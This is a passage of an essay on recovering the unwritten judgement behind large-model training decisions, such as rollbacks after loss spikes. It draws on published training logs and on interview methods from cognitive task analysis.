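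People can also call knowledge tacit because it serves their interests. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that people have used the line between tacit and explicit knowledge to fight labour conflicts and to protect their autonomy as professionals. An engineer who says that a judgement cannot be written down may be right but may also want to remain hard to replace, while a manager who insists that everything can be written down may want engineers to be easier to replace.

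### Eight pieces of AI know-how

The table is the author's analysis. It applies Collins's categories to the kinds of judgement that open developers describe. The reasons in the middle column are guesses for an interviewer to check.

| Know-how | Why it is probably unwritten | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The exact data mixture | Concealed: rivals could use it | Permission to read the configuration file, on agreed terms |
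| Experiments that failed | Concealed, often because the paper has no room | Reading run logs, the dated records of what engineers saw and did |
| How far to roll back a run | Mismatched salience: the engineer notes the depth and doesn't think to add the reason | An interview about one real rollback, with the log open |
| Seeing that a loss curve looks wrong | Ostensive | Going through good and bad curves together and marking them up |
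| Habits in setting up or restarting a run | Unrecognised | Observation by an engineer from another team, who asks why |
| Distrust of a benchmark | Mismatched salience, and concealed if the benchmark flatters the company's model | Asking in confidence for cases where a high score misled people |
| A sense that a model's tone is off | Uncognised and collective | Several people judge the same pairs of answers, then discuss where they differ |
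| Deciding that the remaining weaknesses are tolerable | Collective, and partly concealed | Sitting in on release meetings and reconstructing past decisions |

Why something is unwritten depends partly on who is asking. The data mixture is secret from an outside researcher, but strictly speaking it isn't tacit, because it is written in a file that a new engineer at the company can open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. Even with the file, the new engineer would have to ask why the team chose those proportions.

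The rollback row could be wrong in a different way, because Collins's categories assume that there is some knowledge to find, and the K2 Team may have guessed when it chose step 196,000. Shadbolt describes the "particularly nasty situation" of having to produce knowledge in a field with no systematic practice. If an interviewer presses for a reason, the engineer may well invent one on the spot. If the choice was a guess, it would be better to record that and what happened next.

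Tone is probably the hardest of the eight to record. If several experienced people agree about which answers sound wrong, there is something to learn, even if none of them can explain it. If they disagree, the "sense" may be one person's taste. Either way, the examples will become outdated, because a tone that suits users this year may irritate them later.

### How quickly rivals catch up

A sceptic could accept the categories and still object that nearly everything important at the frontier is simply secret. If the know-how required apprenticeship, companies that had never worked with the leaders should take years to match them, but developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it in months.

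In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

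The true gap is probably longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. *How far behind are open models* (2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months when the test data is public but 8 to 10 months when it is private. It attributes the difference to open developers partly training to the public tests or failing to keep test questions out of their training data, which is a good reason for an engineer to distrust a benchmark. Some of the private results may exaggerate the gap, because the outside companies that run the open models for these tests sometimes run them badly. But even ten months is much shorter than the 20 years that sapphire took.

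The length of the delay is weak evidence of the kind of knowledge involved. Two laboratories, one British and one French, were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the second version of the TEA laser, while others failed even though they had the papers. Repeating the sapphire measurements took two decades, partly because the Cold War had kept the groups apart and some Western physicists doubted the result. A physicist told Collins that an older laser took so much patience to start that nobody would believe in it without knowing that it worked, but "once you know it will go you can do it." AI developers, unlike the physicists who doubted the sapphire result, can see that a given level of performance is possible.

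Rivals can also acquire tacit knowledge, or do without it, in ways that benchmark comparisons don't show. They can hire people who have trained large models before and who bring their judgement with them, much as visiting scientists did with the laser. They can run their own experiments and make the same mistakes. In July 1999, an Australian group reported that it had repeated the sapphire measurement independently with tungsten wire. Rivals can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which may copy some of its abilities without teaching anyone how its developers made decisions, much as one British laboratory bought a TEA laser after failing to build one. How much each route contributes to the speed of open-weight developers is unknown, so the short delay fits the sceptic's view and Collins's about equally well.

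A good deal of frontier know-how is probably concealed, as the sceptic says, and some fields, such as nuclear weapon design, combine strict secrecy with skills that are hard to write down. But engineers who were free to speak still could not convey all of it in words. The Moscow group had published the advice about grease, yet the Glasgow group still needed Checkhov there in person. A better test than the delay between models would be to give a complete recipe to capable engineers who had never trained a large model and see where they got stuck.

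## Starting from training logs

An elicitor, the person trying to get know-how out of an expert, should read the run log before speaking to anyone who was there. Amidon's firefighters misremembered a single search, and an engineer recalling one bad night out of sixty will probably do no better. The log also helps the elicitor work out what to ask, which the physicists copying the TEA laser often didn't know. For example, if the log shows that a team went back 2,000 steps further than its own rule required, the elicitor can ask why.

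Reading the log first does have a drawback, because it draws the interviewer's attention to whatever a person or program happened to record. An engineer who looks at an odd curve and decides to leave it alone may write nothing down. But only an interviewer who has read the log can point to a spike with no entry beside it and ask who was watching.

### Finding the choices nobody explained

*K2-Horizon* contains a good passage to practise on. At step 84,114 of the largest model's first training phase, the loss began to climb from about 0.9 and reached 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high when that attempt ended at step 84,547. Training then resumed from step 82,001, and the loss did not spike again over the same steps.

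The team's monitor has a rule for this. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, writes it as

rollback step = ⌊spike step / *I*⌋ × *I*,

where *I* is the number of steps between checkpoints and the brackets mean rounding down. With a spike at 84,114 and a checkpoint every 250 steps, the rule gives 336 × 250 = 84,000. The run went back to 82,000. Somebody probably decided on the other 2,000 steps, and the elicitor should put a mark there.

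The same routine works for the rest of a log. The elicitor separates what the software did by itself from what a person did, then works out what the written rule or plan called for in each case and marks every difference. Beside each mark, the elicitor records the readings the engineer could see at the time, the engineer's other options, and the reason, if it is in the log. If it isn't, the elicitor writes a question for the interview. Nobody seems to have tried this at an AI developer, so the routine may need changing.

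Unusual cases are worth marking even when they break no rule. Of the 40 rollbacks of the K2 Team's largest model, 35 followed a spike, so something else prompted the other five. An engineer is also likely to remember the time the team rolled its 7-billion-parameter model back 22,124 steps, which was about 440 billion tokens of training and five times as far as the larger model ever went back.

AI agents may be able to do some of the first reading. In *No Second Run* (2026), agents searched the metrics, code, configurations and data pipelines of two pilot runs and a main pretraining run, and helped resolve five problems that involved more than one of these sources. When pilot models began producing advertisements, for example, the investigation led back to advertisements and poor web pages left in the training data. An agent that can find the cause of a fault could probably also list the places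 where the engineers departed from their own rule, though finding out why a person chose one remedy over another is a different task.

### Meta's OPT-175B logbook

The best-known public log covers OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that Meta built to roughly match GPT-3. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the model, dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and describes a 114-page logbook about the on-call engineers who kept the run going. It estimates that the chips were doing useful training for only 52 to 59 per cent of that time. Meta released the logbook with the model, hoping to show newcomers what happens behind the scenes.

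On the forum Hacker News, nharada called the logbook "the true secret sauce", and another reader noticed that the engineers used no special software and added new entries at the top of a document. An elicitor should therefore start at the bottom, because reading from the top reveals how each decision turned out before what the engineers knew when they made it.

The run used 992 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) attributes at least 35 manual restarts over the two months to hardware failures. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set the faulty ones aside and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines and estimate that the software restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times. A Hacker News reader quoted a log entry reporting that the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster".

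*Interactive Training* (2025), which presents a tool for adjusting a model while it trains, cites the 35 restarts as a sign of how much experts already intervene. Most of the restarts probably took less skill than this suggests. Replacing a broken machine takes diagnosis but little judgement about how the model is learning. An elicitor who ranks the nights by number of restarts will spend a lot of time on hardware faults.

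The more revealing entries concern divergences, when the loss climbs and does not come back down. Zhang and colleagues found that a run would recover if they restarted it from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate (the setting for how much each training step changes the model). They chose a checkpoint where the loss scalar was at least 1.0. This multiplier keeps very small numbers from vanishing in 16-bit arithmetic, and it tended to crash to zero when the run diverged. The size of the activations, the signals passing through the model's final layer, also had to shrink after the restart point instead of growing without limit.

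This is close to a complete recipe for a rollback, but the second condition depends on a judgement it doesn't explain. Anyone can look up the loss scalar at a given checkpoint, but not what the activations will do after a restart with a different learning rate. The engineers may have gone by how the old run behaved after that point, or tried several checkpoints and kept the one that worked, and a newcomer would need to know which.

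They also made other changes mid-run. Early on, they lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They switched to a simpler optimizer, saw progress stall and switched back. Resetting the loss scalar fixed some divergences but not others. Zhang and colleagues give the outcome of each experiment in a few words and don't say how long the engineers waited before abandoning the ones that failed.

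BigScience, an open research collaboration, kept similar chronicles for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. It started the training run on 11 March 2022 on 416 chips and expected it to take three to four months (BigScience, 2022). A prequel to the chronicles covers earlier trials with a model of more than 100 billion parameters, where changing the random seed to get past an instability usually just moved the trouble elsewhere. The trouble similarly moved forward after the K2 Team's rollback to step 196,000.

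There are few logs like these. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists six from 2021 to 2023, one of which is a section of a paper, *BloombergGPT* (2023). The loss graph in that paper omits other attempts, partial runs that a rollback overwrote, and strategies that were not used in the final model. The Bloomberg team says it left these out to keep the graph clear, but an elicitor who started from the graph would see a smooth run with almost no decisions.

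### Marin's bad spike

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, kept a record that reads more like a diary. It began a report on the loss spikes in its 32-billion-parameter model on 25 June and last edited it on 7 October. About a month before the report began, a colleague had posted the loss curve online and received contradictory advice. Some people said the run was doomed, while others the team trusted said in private that it was probably fine.

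The table follows the team from there, with the marks an elicitor might add.

| What the team did | Reason in the report | Question for the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on despite the spikes | The loss recovered quickly, and the model was well ahead of earlier ones for the same computing | How slow a recovery would have worried you? |
| Tightened the cap on gradients, skipped outlying steps and clipped updates | Large updates always came just before the loss spikes | How long did you give each remedy? |
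| Decided that one small spike was serious | The loss did not settle back to its old level: "I dunno why" | When did you stop expecting it to recover? |
| Skipped the offending step, then tried Muon, a different optimizer | None for choosing these two | What made you give up on Muon? |
| Added QK Norm, which rescales the numbers the model compares when deciding what to attend to | Everyone else had learned to use it, and starting again would waste computing | What would have made you throw the result away? |

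The last change altered the model's architecture during training. The team kept the optimizer's saved state and gradually raised the learning rate from a low value. The run had caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens, or fewer than 200 steps. The report concludes that a team can change something major mid-run and it will be okay, but this is based on one success, and the author had acknowledged beforehand that the model might blow up.

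Marin also gives two reasons for originally leaving out QK Norm. The first is that the team was "too proud, too foolish". The second, given in brackets, is that trial models with 22 and 70 billion parameters had trained smoothly. A newcomer who takes the joke literally will think the team was careless, when it had tested at two sizes and got misleading results. An interviewer should ask about those trials.

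In another Marin entry, *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the loss was rising near the end of training. The engineers tried a small extra penalty in a short test run, found that the loss stopped rising, and then used the penalty in the real run. They also repeated the faulty run while tracking the weights and saw the output layer "going haywire" well before the loss rose. Both extra runs are evidence of what the engineers suspected, even if nobody wrote it down.

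### From judgement to rule

Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate and chose checkpoints by hand, but by 2025 other teams had software that did much the same. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the Ling Team at the Chinese company Ant Group handled spikes while training a model with 290 billion parameters. The team worries little about narrow spikes, which last only a few steps, but warns that wide ones can push test scores down almost to chance. When the software detects a spike, it skips that update and saves the data to try again. If the spike persists, the software lowers the learning rate for that step.

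Even a written rule can leave questions. *Every FLOP Counts* describes two different procedures. In one passage, the software mixes the saved data at random into later batches. In another, it retries the step, and only for wide spikes. An immediate retry shows whether the same data fails twice, but mixing doesn't, because it spreads the data among other text. Someone rebuilding the system would have to find out which procedure the team ran.

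In *K2-V2*, the K2 Team's software rolls the run back only after a wide spike, not a narrow one, because the team had seen wide spikes hurt the model's later test results. The software detects wide spikes with the same kind of two-threshold test as K2-Horizon's monitor.

To count spikes afterwards, the team uses a different measure, a robust *z*-score:

*z* = (*y* − *m*) / (1.4826 × MAD).

*y* is the loss at a given step, and *m* is the median loss over the most recent steps, in a window about 1 per cent as long as the planned run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the losses in that window from their own running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the fluctuations follow a bell curve. The team uses medians because one huge spike barely changes them, but would raise an average and make the next spike look normal. Any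 step with *z* above 5 counts as a spike.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose the median is 0.900, the MAD is 0.010 and the loss jumps to 0.980. Then

*z* = (0.980 − 0.900) / (1.4826 × 0.010) = 0.080 / 0.014826 ≈ 5.4,

so the step counts as a spike. A loss of 0.970 would give about 4.7 and would not count. If the curve had been noisier, with a MAD of 0.015, even 0.980 would score only 3.6. None of these would make K2-Horizon's monitor restart the run, because one high step is not enough.

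Although the formula is exact, it depends on choices people made. *K2-V2* gives no reason for using 5 rather than 4 or 6, or for a window of 1 per cent, and different choices would give different counts. The team also scores every attempt against the path that led to the final model, which nobody knows for certain during the run. So the *z*-score is better suited to writing the history of a run than to helping the engineer on call.

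A more practical weakness is that the monitor's thresholds are fixed loss values. *K2-Horizon* warns that engineers must reset them if the usual loss shifts, and it did shift in the second phase, which used new data. The loss averaged 1.10 at the start of that phase and 0.98 at the end, so ordinary training was nearly always above the lower threshold of 0.97. With the original settings, a single noisy step above 1.2 could have triggered a restart. Somebody presumably changed them, and an elicitor would want to know who noticed the problem and how they picked the new values.

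Other rules already include the judgement that someone had to learn before writing them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, advises against stopping a run just because the model's outputs have become less varied, since that can be a sign of healthy learning. The software should instead issue a warning, and stop the run only if the rewards have also become nearly uniform and results on unseen tasks have stopped improving.

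As rules handle more of the routine cases, people make fewer but harder decisions. An elicitor then has fewer entries to go through, which helps as long as the developer keeps the failed attempts. The K2 Team kept them, and 222 of the 376 spike episodes across both phases of its largest run were on discarded stretches. Most of the team's smaller models had fewer spikes. The 3.7-billion-parameter model had 226 episodes, all but one on the accepted path, so its finished history would show nearly all of them.

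### The seven patterns on a training run

Nobody seems to have applied Batra and colleagues' seven patterns to a training run, so the matches below are a first attempt.

| Pattern | Entry from a training record | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity shift | Marin repeats a faulty run with tracking of the weights switched on (*916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*) | Fair |
| Reflective loop | Meta's engineers check the loss scalar and the activations before choosing a restart point (Zhang and colleagues) | Poor, because most checks leave no trace |
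| Note-to-self | The Muon run went wrong a little later than the original, which "might be worth investigating" (Marin) | Poor, because such notes are rare |
| External link | A link to a paper that had also found large updates coming before loss spikes (Marin) | Good where engineers bother |
| Segment | A second phase begins with new data and a fresh optimizer (*K2-Horizon*) | Good |
| Branch | The team stops lowering the learning rate at 1 per cent of its peak instead of going to zero (*K2-V2*) | Good |
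| Revision loop | The run returns from step 84,547 to step 82,000 (*K2-Horizon*) | Good |

Branches and revision loops fit training logs best because both change what the software does, which leaves a record of step numbers and settings even if the engineer writes nothing. *K2-V2* also explains its branch unusually well. Small trials had supported lowering the learning rate to zero. But late in the main run, the loss and the overall size of the weights almost stopped changing, and the team suspected that the adjustments had become too small for the computer's arithmetic. Like the baker's note about wet dough, this explanation gives the rule, the departure and the condition for departing. It also presents the reason as a guess, which was unnecessary in the baker's note.

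The word "branch" will cause confusion. The K2 Team uses "abandoned branch" for a stretch of training that a rollback has replaced, which Batra and colleagues would classify as a revision loop. Anyone labelling a training log with the craft grammar should probably write "departure" instead of "branch".

Reflective loops are hard to identify in training logs because the logs don't record checks that lead to no action. A camera can film a machine knitter pulling out a needle to check the tension. But if an engineer checks a graph and decides that all is well, the log shows only that training continued, even though the engineer has also made a judgement, perhaps a very good one. Counting only the checks that led to action would make the engineers look far more interventionist than they are.

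### Hands and instruments

Recording takes engineers little effort, whereas bakers have to interrupt their work to film it. Training software automatically logs the loss at every step, and the K2 Team published the logs of 58 runs and 380 checkpoints. Engineers can also copy a checkpoint, try a different change on each copy and keep the better result, which a carver can't do with a half-finished spoon. Marin's engineers did more or less this when they tested the penalty on a separate run. Researchers studying a craft can only ask about the alternatives a maker didn't try, but anyone with enough chips can sometimes run an engineer's untried alternatives years later.

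*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that "engineering issues" broke into seven segments over about 29 days. Each restart repeated some steps of the previous segment, so the team could verify that the run had resumed correctly by comparing hashes (short codes computed from the data). This automatic record is excellent evidence that the restarts worked, but it doesn't show what the engineering issues were or what anyone considered doing about them.

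A machinist can feel how hard to push, but an engineer learns about a model through numbers such as the loss, the gradient norm and the size of the activations. A later reader can in principle see the same numbers, so less of the skill should be lost than in crafts that depend on touch. The exceptions are mostly in reading what the model writes, where an engineer may sense that the tone is off even though none of these numbers measure it.

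But an elicitor who has the same numbers as the engineer may not be seeing what the engineer saw. In one graph, *K2-Horizon* plots the loss at every step in grey and the running median of 201 steps in colour. A spike lasting a single step is obvious in the grey line but doesn't show in the coloured one. If the engineer on call was watching a smoothed curve, they didn't react to the spike because they couldn't see it. So the elicitor should ask for the dashboard as it looked that night, with the same smoothing and scale, and hide everything that came later.

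The records mostly lack the reasons for engineers' decisions. *Interactive Training* logs every human intervention so that others can replay the run, but it requires users who know when to intervene and what to do. The template for failed runs in *What Broke & Why* includes the symptom, the root cause, the fix, the one variable that changed and a list of software versions, but not the options the engineer rejected.

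*AutoTrainess* (2026) has a better log format, designed for AI agents that train other models. Each entry has a "Motivation" field for what prompted the attempt and another field for whether the result supported the hypothesis. Human engineers could use the same two fields with almost no extra effort. However, the agents fill in the whole entry after the attempt, when the result is already available. A person doing the same might remember a better reason than the one they had, so it would be safer to ask engineers for the motivation before they restart a run.

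## Interviewing an engineer about one hard decision

A run log may show that an engineer went back 2,000 steps further than the rule required, but it usually doesn't show why. Most engineers could answer the question "How do you decide how far to roll back?", but studies of surgeons suggest that the answer would leave out most of the decisions.

### What experts leave out

In 2010, researchers filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compares what the experts said with a list of 46 steps. On average, they left out 71 per cent of the steps that involved clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13 per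 cent of the time.

The same experts then had an interview based on cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding the judgements and cues behind skilled work. They described 44 per cent of the steps when speaking freely, and this rose to 66 per cent after they were prompted. The prompts always came second, so some of the gain may have come from trying a second time. The researchers also built the list of steps from the same kind of interview with three other surgeons, so the list probably lacks whatever such interviews tend to miss.

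Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a tube that carries blood past a damaged stretch of artery. Four described the procedure from memory, five could use visual aids and surgical instruments, and one had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who relied on memory left out nearly 70 per cent of the decisions, and those with instruments did better. The interview gave an account about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the others, but it was with only one surgeon, who may just have been good at explaining.

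Nobody seems to have measured what AI engineers leave out when they describe their work, and there is no agreed list of steps for rolling back a run against which to score their descriptions. But the airway experts left out decisions more often than actions, and training logs do too. An engineer's general description may therefore add little to the log.

### One incident, several times

In the critical decision method, the interviewer asks about one difficult incident instead of asking general questions. The interviewer goes through the incident with the engineer several times, asking for something different each time. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the method by interviewing fire commanders, and Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain it in a report for the US Army, *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*.

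One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the usual harness, realised it would not work, then considered and rejected another standard piece of equipment. Then he thought of a ladder belt, ran through the rescue in his mind and went ahead. He never compared the three. Klein and MacGregor argue that experienced people under time pressure mostly decide like this. They recognise a situation as typical, which brings the usual response to mind, and they look for another only if the first seems unworkable. If that is right, asking experts how they choose between options often means asking about something they didn't do.

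The interviewer first chooses an incident, preferably one from the past three months in which someone with less experience might have failed. Mistakes are also good incidents. Cibulski, Dimara and colleagues interviewed engineers who improve designs by reading plots of simulation results (*Supporting Domain Characterization in Visualization Design Studies With the Critical Decision Method*). They discarded one session, on a signal filter, because the participant was an early-stage PhD student who had followed a routine procedure, which they realised only when they heard the story. At an AI developer, a restart after a hardware fault would often be too routine as well. A calm training run may offer few other incidents, since the K2 Team rolled back four of the models in *K2-Horizon* at most 1.2 times per 100,000 steps.

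The engineer then tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts only to clear up small points. Klein and MacGregor found that this made people more cooperative, because the interviewer came across as a listener rather than an interrogator.

Next, the interviewer builds a timeline of the events, notes what the engineer knew at each point, and reads it back for correction. Cibulski and colleagues skipped reading it back and regretted losing the chance to catch their own mistakes. They also struggled to build a timeline from a story they had just heard. An interviewer who has already read the run log can bring a draft timeline.

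On the next pass, the interviewer stops wherever the engineer could have acted differently and asks what they noticed, wanted and expected. The interviewer can leave hypothetical questions for a final pass. The questions below are Klein and MacGregor's, adapted to a rollback.

| What the interviewer wants to learn | Question |
|---|---|
| Cues | What were you looking at when you stopped treating this as an ordinary spike? |
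| Trust in the information | How sure were you that the reading was right? |
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve at that moment, and did it change? |
| Options | What else could you have done? Did you think of it at the time? |
| Earlier cases | Did this remind you of another run? |
| Missing information | What did you want to know that you couldn't find out? |
| What would have changed the decision | What would you have had to see to leave the run alone? |
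| Novice mistakes | What would someone in their first month have done here? |

The question about novices is useful when engineers find their own choice too obvious to explain, because they may still be able to describe how someone else would get it wrong. Cues are harder to elicit, and Klein and MacGregor admit particular difficulty with those behind quick, recognitional decisions, which people make without much conscious thought. They had less trouble when the person had time to deliberate. An engineer who spent 40 minutes on a rollback should therefore be easier to interview than one who knew what to do after a single look at the curve.

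The design engineers interviewed by Cibulski and colleagues are the closest match to someone reading a loss curve. Each of the three usable sessions lasted 90 minutes and had two interviewers, who asked questions such as "Where do you see that in the visualization?" A water-turbine designer explained that a sharply curved pressure line goes with a large change in blade angle, and that experience had taught her how to reshape the blade to avoid it. Her answer links something visible on a plot to a cause and a remedy. An interviewer would want the same from an engineer who says that a loss curve looks wrong.

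### A version that takes less practice

A critical decision interview can last two hours, and it takes skill to find a good incident and keep the account clear. Laura Militello, who worked with Klein, led the development of a simpler set of methods for the US Navy, called applied cognitive task analysis. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes the three interviews in the set, which people can use together or separately.

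The first is the task diagram, in which the interviewer asks the expert to break a task into three to six steps and say which of them take difficult thinking. This generally takes 20 minutes or less. For a rollback, the steps might be noticing the trouble, finding the cause, choosing a checkpoint, deciding what to change and checking that the run has recovered. An engineer would probably pick finding the cause and choosing a checkpoint as the difficult ones.

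In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for short examples of different aspects of expertise instead of one long story. The expert might describe a time when they noticed something others had missed, or had to improvise. The interviewer also asks about times when the expert's judgement disagreed with the equipment. That question would suit a release team well, because engineers could describe models that scored well but still seemed wrong.

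In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario and then answers questions about it like those in the critical decision method. No one has to find or remember a real incident. The scenario can be simple. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia, used charts showing which tasks overlapped at each moment of an operation. For model training, an interviewer could show engineers at several companies the same spike from the K2 Team's published logs and compare their answers, without asking anyone about their employer's runs.

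Militello tested the methods by teaching them in a six-hour workshop to psychology graduate students who were new to them. Twelve of the students then interviewed firefighters, and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Subject experts and psychologists rated the results without knowing which group a student belonged to. Militello concludes that the students obtained accurate and relevant material about how people in these jobs think. This result is encouraging for a developer with no trained interviewers. But the raters did not judge how much the students had missed, and Militello had helped to design the methods.

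### Showing people what they saw

Researchers can ask people to think aloud while they work or to recall their thoughts afterwards. *Why the gaze behavior of expert physicians and novice medical students differ* describes drawbacks of both methods. Thinking aloud can interfere with the task, and people think faster than they speak. Recalling thoughts afterwards avoids both problems but relies on memory. Cued recall is a compromise in which the person talks afterwards while looking at a recording of what happened.

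For *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, Dias, Zenati and colleagues filmed one coronary bypass operation from the patient's arrival to departure and cut the film into 14 clips, one for each main step. They showed the clips to nine experts, three each from surgery, anaesthesia and perfusion (running the heart-lung machine). After each clip, the interviewer asked the experts where they would need to make a decision, what people had to tell each other, what might go wrong, and how they would prevent or solve it.

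The nine interviews produced about 16 hours of recordings and 137 items that Dias and colleagues call cognitive processes: 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. Five of the decision points were about taking the patient off the heart-lung machine, and all nine experts mentioned deciding when to do it.

We can't tell how many of the 137 items came from watching the film, because no comparison group answered the questions without it. The experts may have produced many of them because the interviewer asked the same questions 14 times. The interviewer also asked what they usually do at each step, so the film served more as a shared example than as a reminder of their own decisions.

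A replayed loss curve could do both jobs, especially if the interviewer reveals it a little at a time.

### How far to believe the answers

The best support for these interviews comes from nursing. Necrotizing enterocolitis is a bowel disease that kills many of the premature babies who develop it, and its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the critical decision method with 14 highly experienced neonatal nurses and five less experienced ones. Textbooks mostly listed abdominal signs without separating early from late ones. The experienced nurses also watched for signs of infection elsewhere in the body, such as a change in colour or activity. If these appeared with two or more early digestive signs, such as a growing waistline, the nurse would usually tell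 a doctor.

The interviews recovered knowledge that the textbooks lacked. Two people who separately coded a sample of the transcripts agreed well on which cues the nurses had described, but less well on what the nurses did. Militello found few differences between the two groups of nurses, which is awkward for a method meant to capture expertise. She suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn the strategies. Militello's 2026 report describes other nursing studies in which a separate sample of nurses judged the findings of such interviews accurate, useful and specific. Paediatricians in Cincinnati have since used the same method to build training in recognising sepsis.

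However, a nurse's confidence in a cue does not prove that the cue appeared before the disease, and there are three reasons to doubt what people say about their own past decisions.

One problem is memory. Militello mentions research in which people described an incident in the same way three and five months after first telling it. This shows that the story is stable, but someone who has settled on a wrong version can repeat it just as consistently. Klein and MacGregor had the impression that people remember critical incidents well even after a year because they have thought about them and discussed them since, but discussion can also make a story neater than the events were. The practical remedy is to use records. Cibulski and colleagues encouraged their engineers to bring their own documents, and the engineers seemed to have little trouble remembering, though nobody checked whether their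 memories were accurate.

Hindsight can also distort an engineer's account. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how likely that outcome had looked beforehand. An engineer whose deep rollback worked will probably remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. Asking about bad calls as well as good ones helps. After each neonatal nurse had described a case where her suspicion was right, Militello asked for one where it was wrong and one where she had missed the disease. Hiding the end of the loss curve helps less, because the engineer still knows what happened, so a curve from somebody else's run is a fairer test.

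The most serious problem is that people invent reasons without knowing it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study that asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why they chose it, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would.

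Another pair of psychologists, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, replied that people can report fairly well what they were attending to, but are much less reliable about what caused their behaviour. On this view, "What were you looking at?" is a safer question than "Why did you do that?" The critical decision method uses both kinds of question. An engineer who is asked which rule they followed may name one they didn't follow. When asked about other options, they may list some they never considered, especially if Klein and MacGregor are right that experts often consider only one. The interviewer should therefore ask separately whether the engineer thought of each option at the time.

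A second reply is that an invented reason can still be useful if it predicts well. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the intuition of ten machine-learning researchers. Each question described a small artificial dataset and three ways of training a model on it, and the researcher had to pick the one that would work best. The researchers averaged 51 per cent and the best scored 66 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. A simple decision tree, built from the results of similar experiments, scored about 62 per cent on a larger set of the questions. Ren and colleagues note that its rules closely resemble the rules of thumb that people use.

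So a few written rules may do better than the average researcher, whether or not they describe how anyone thinks. The experiments were tiny and were not language-model runs, and the tree had the advantage of learning from past results. Still, given the researchers' scores, an elicitor can record an engineer's judgement perfectly and end up with a poor rule.

### An invented interview about a rollback

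This example and its numbers are invented. A training run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. At 01:50 the loss spikes at step 61,340. The engineer on call restarts from step 61,000, as the written rule requires, and at 02:55 the loss spikes again, at step 61,250. At 03:35 she goes back to step 58,500, and the run recovers.

A month later, an elicitor who has read the log interviews her. The table starts with her answer to the general question.

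| Question or pass | What the engineer says | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| "How do you decide how far to go back?" | "If the loss blows up, I go back to a clean checkpoint." | Very little, because a newcomer wouldn't know what "clean" means |
| The story, uninterrupted | "The first restart didn't hold, so I went deeper." | A failed attempt that the general answer left out |
| The timeline, read back from the log | "Forty minutes? I suppose I was looking at older graphs." | When she did most of her thinking |
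| The replayed curves, stopped every few hundred steps | At step 59,000: "There. The gradient norm stops coming all the way down." | What she means by "clean" |
| Options | "I thought about skipping the batch, but the second spike came 90 steps early." | Why she stopped blaming the data |
| What would have changed the decision | "If the gradient norm had looked normal, I'd have tried another shallow restart." | The condition for going deep |
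| What a novice would have done | "Restarted from 61,000 all night. I did that on my first run." | The likely mistake, and where she learned to avoid it |
| "Why 58,500 and not 59,000?" | "One more checkpoint for luck." | A guess, which the record should call a guess |

The timeline pass works because the log has no entries between 02:55 and 03:35, and she had forgotten those 40 minutes. The answer about the batch is the easiest to check. A batch that the run read at step 61,340 could not have caused a spike at step 61,250, so that batch was at least not the whole problem.

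The replay produces her most interesting answer, which is also the least trustworthy. She says that the gradient norm showed signs of trouble more than 2,000 steps before the first spike, whereas the K2 Team saw hints only in the last ten steps. Her run may have been different. But she already knows where the trouble started, and anyone who searches a noisy curve for an early sign will probably find one.

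The elicitor can test this by searching the log for other times when the gradient norm stayed high and counting how many led to a spike. The elicitor can also show her stretches of curve from other runs, half of which end just before a spike, and ask which ones she would worry about. If she does no better than chance, the elicitor should keep what she did in the record and drop her explanation.

Even if she does well, the cue may not work for the next model. In *K2-V2*, the great majority of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training, while in *K2-Horizon* they continued until late in training. An engineer who had learned from the earlier model might reasonably have treated a late spike as more alarming than it was.

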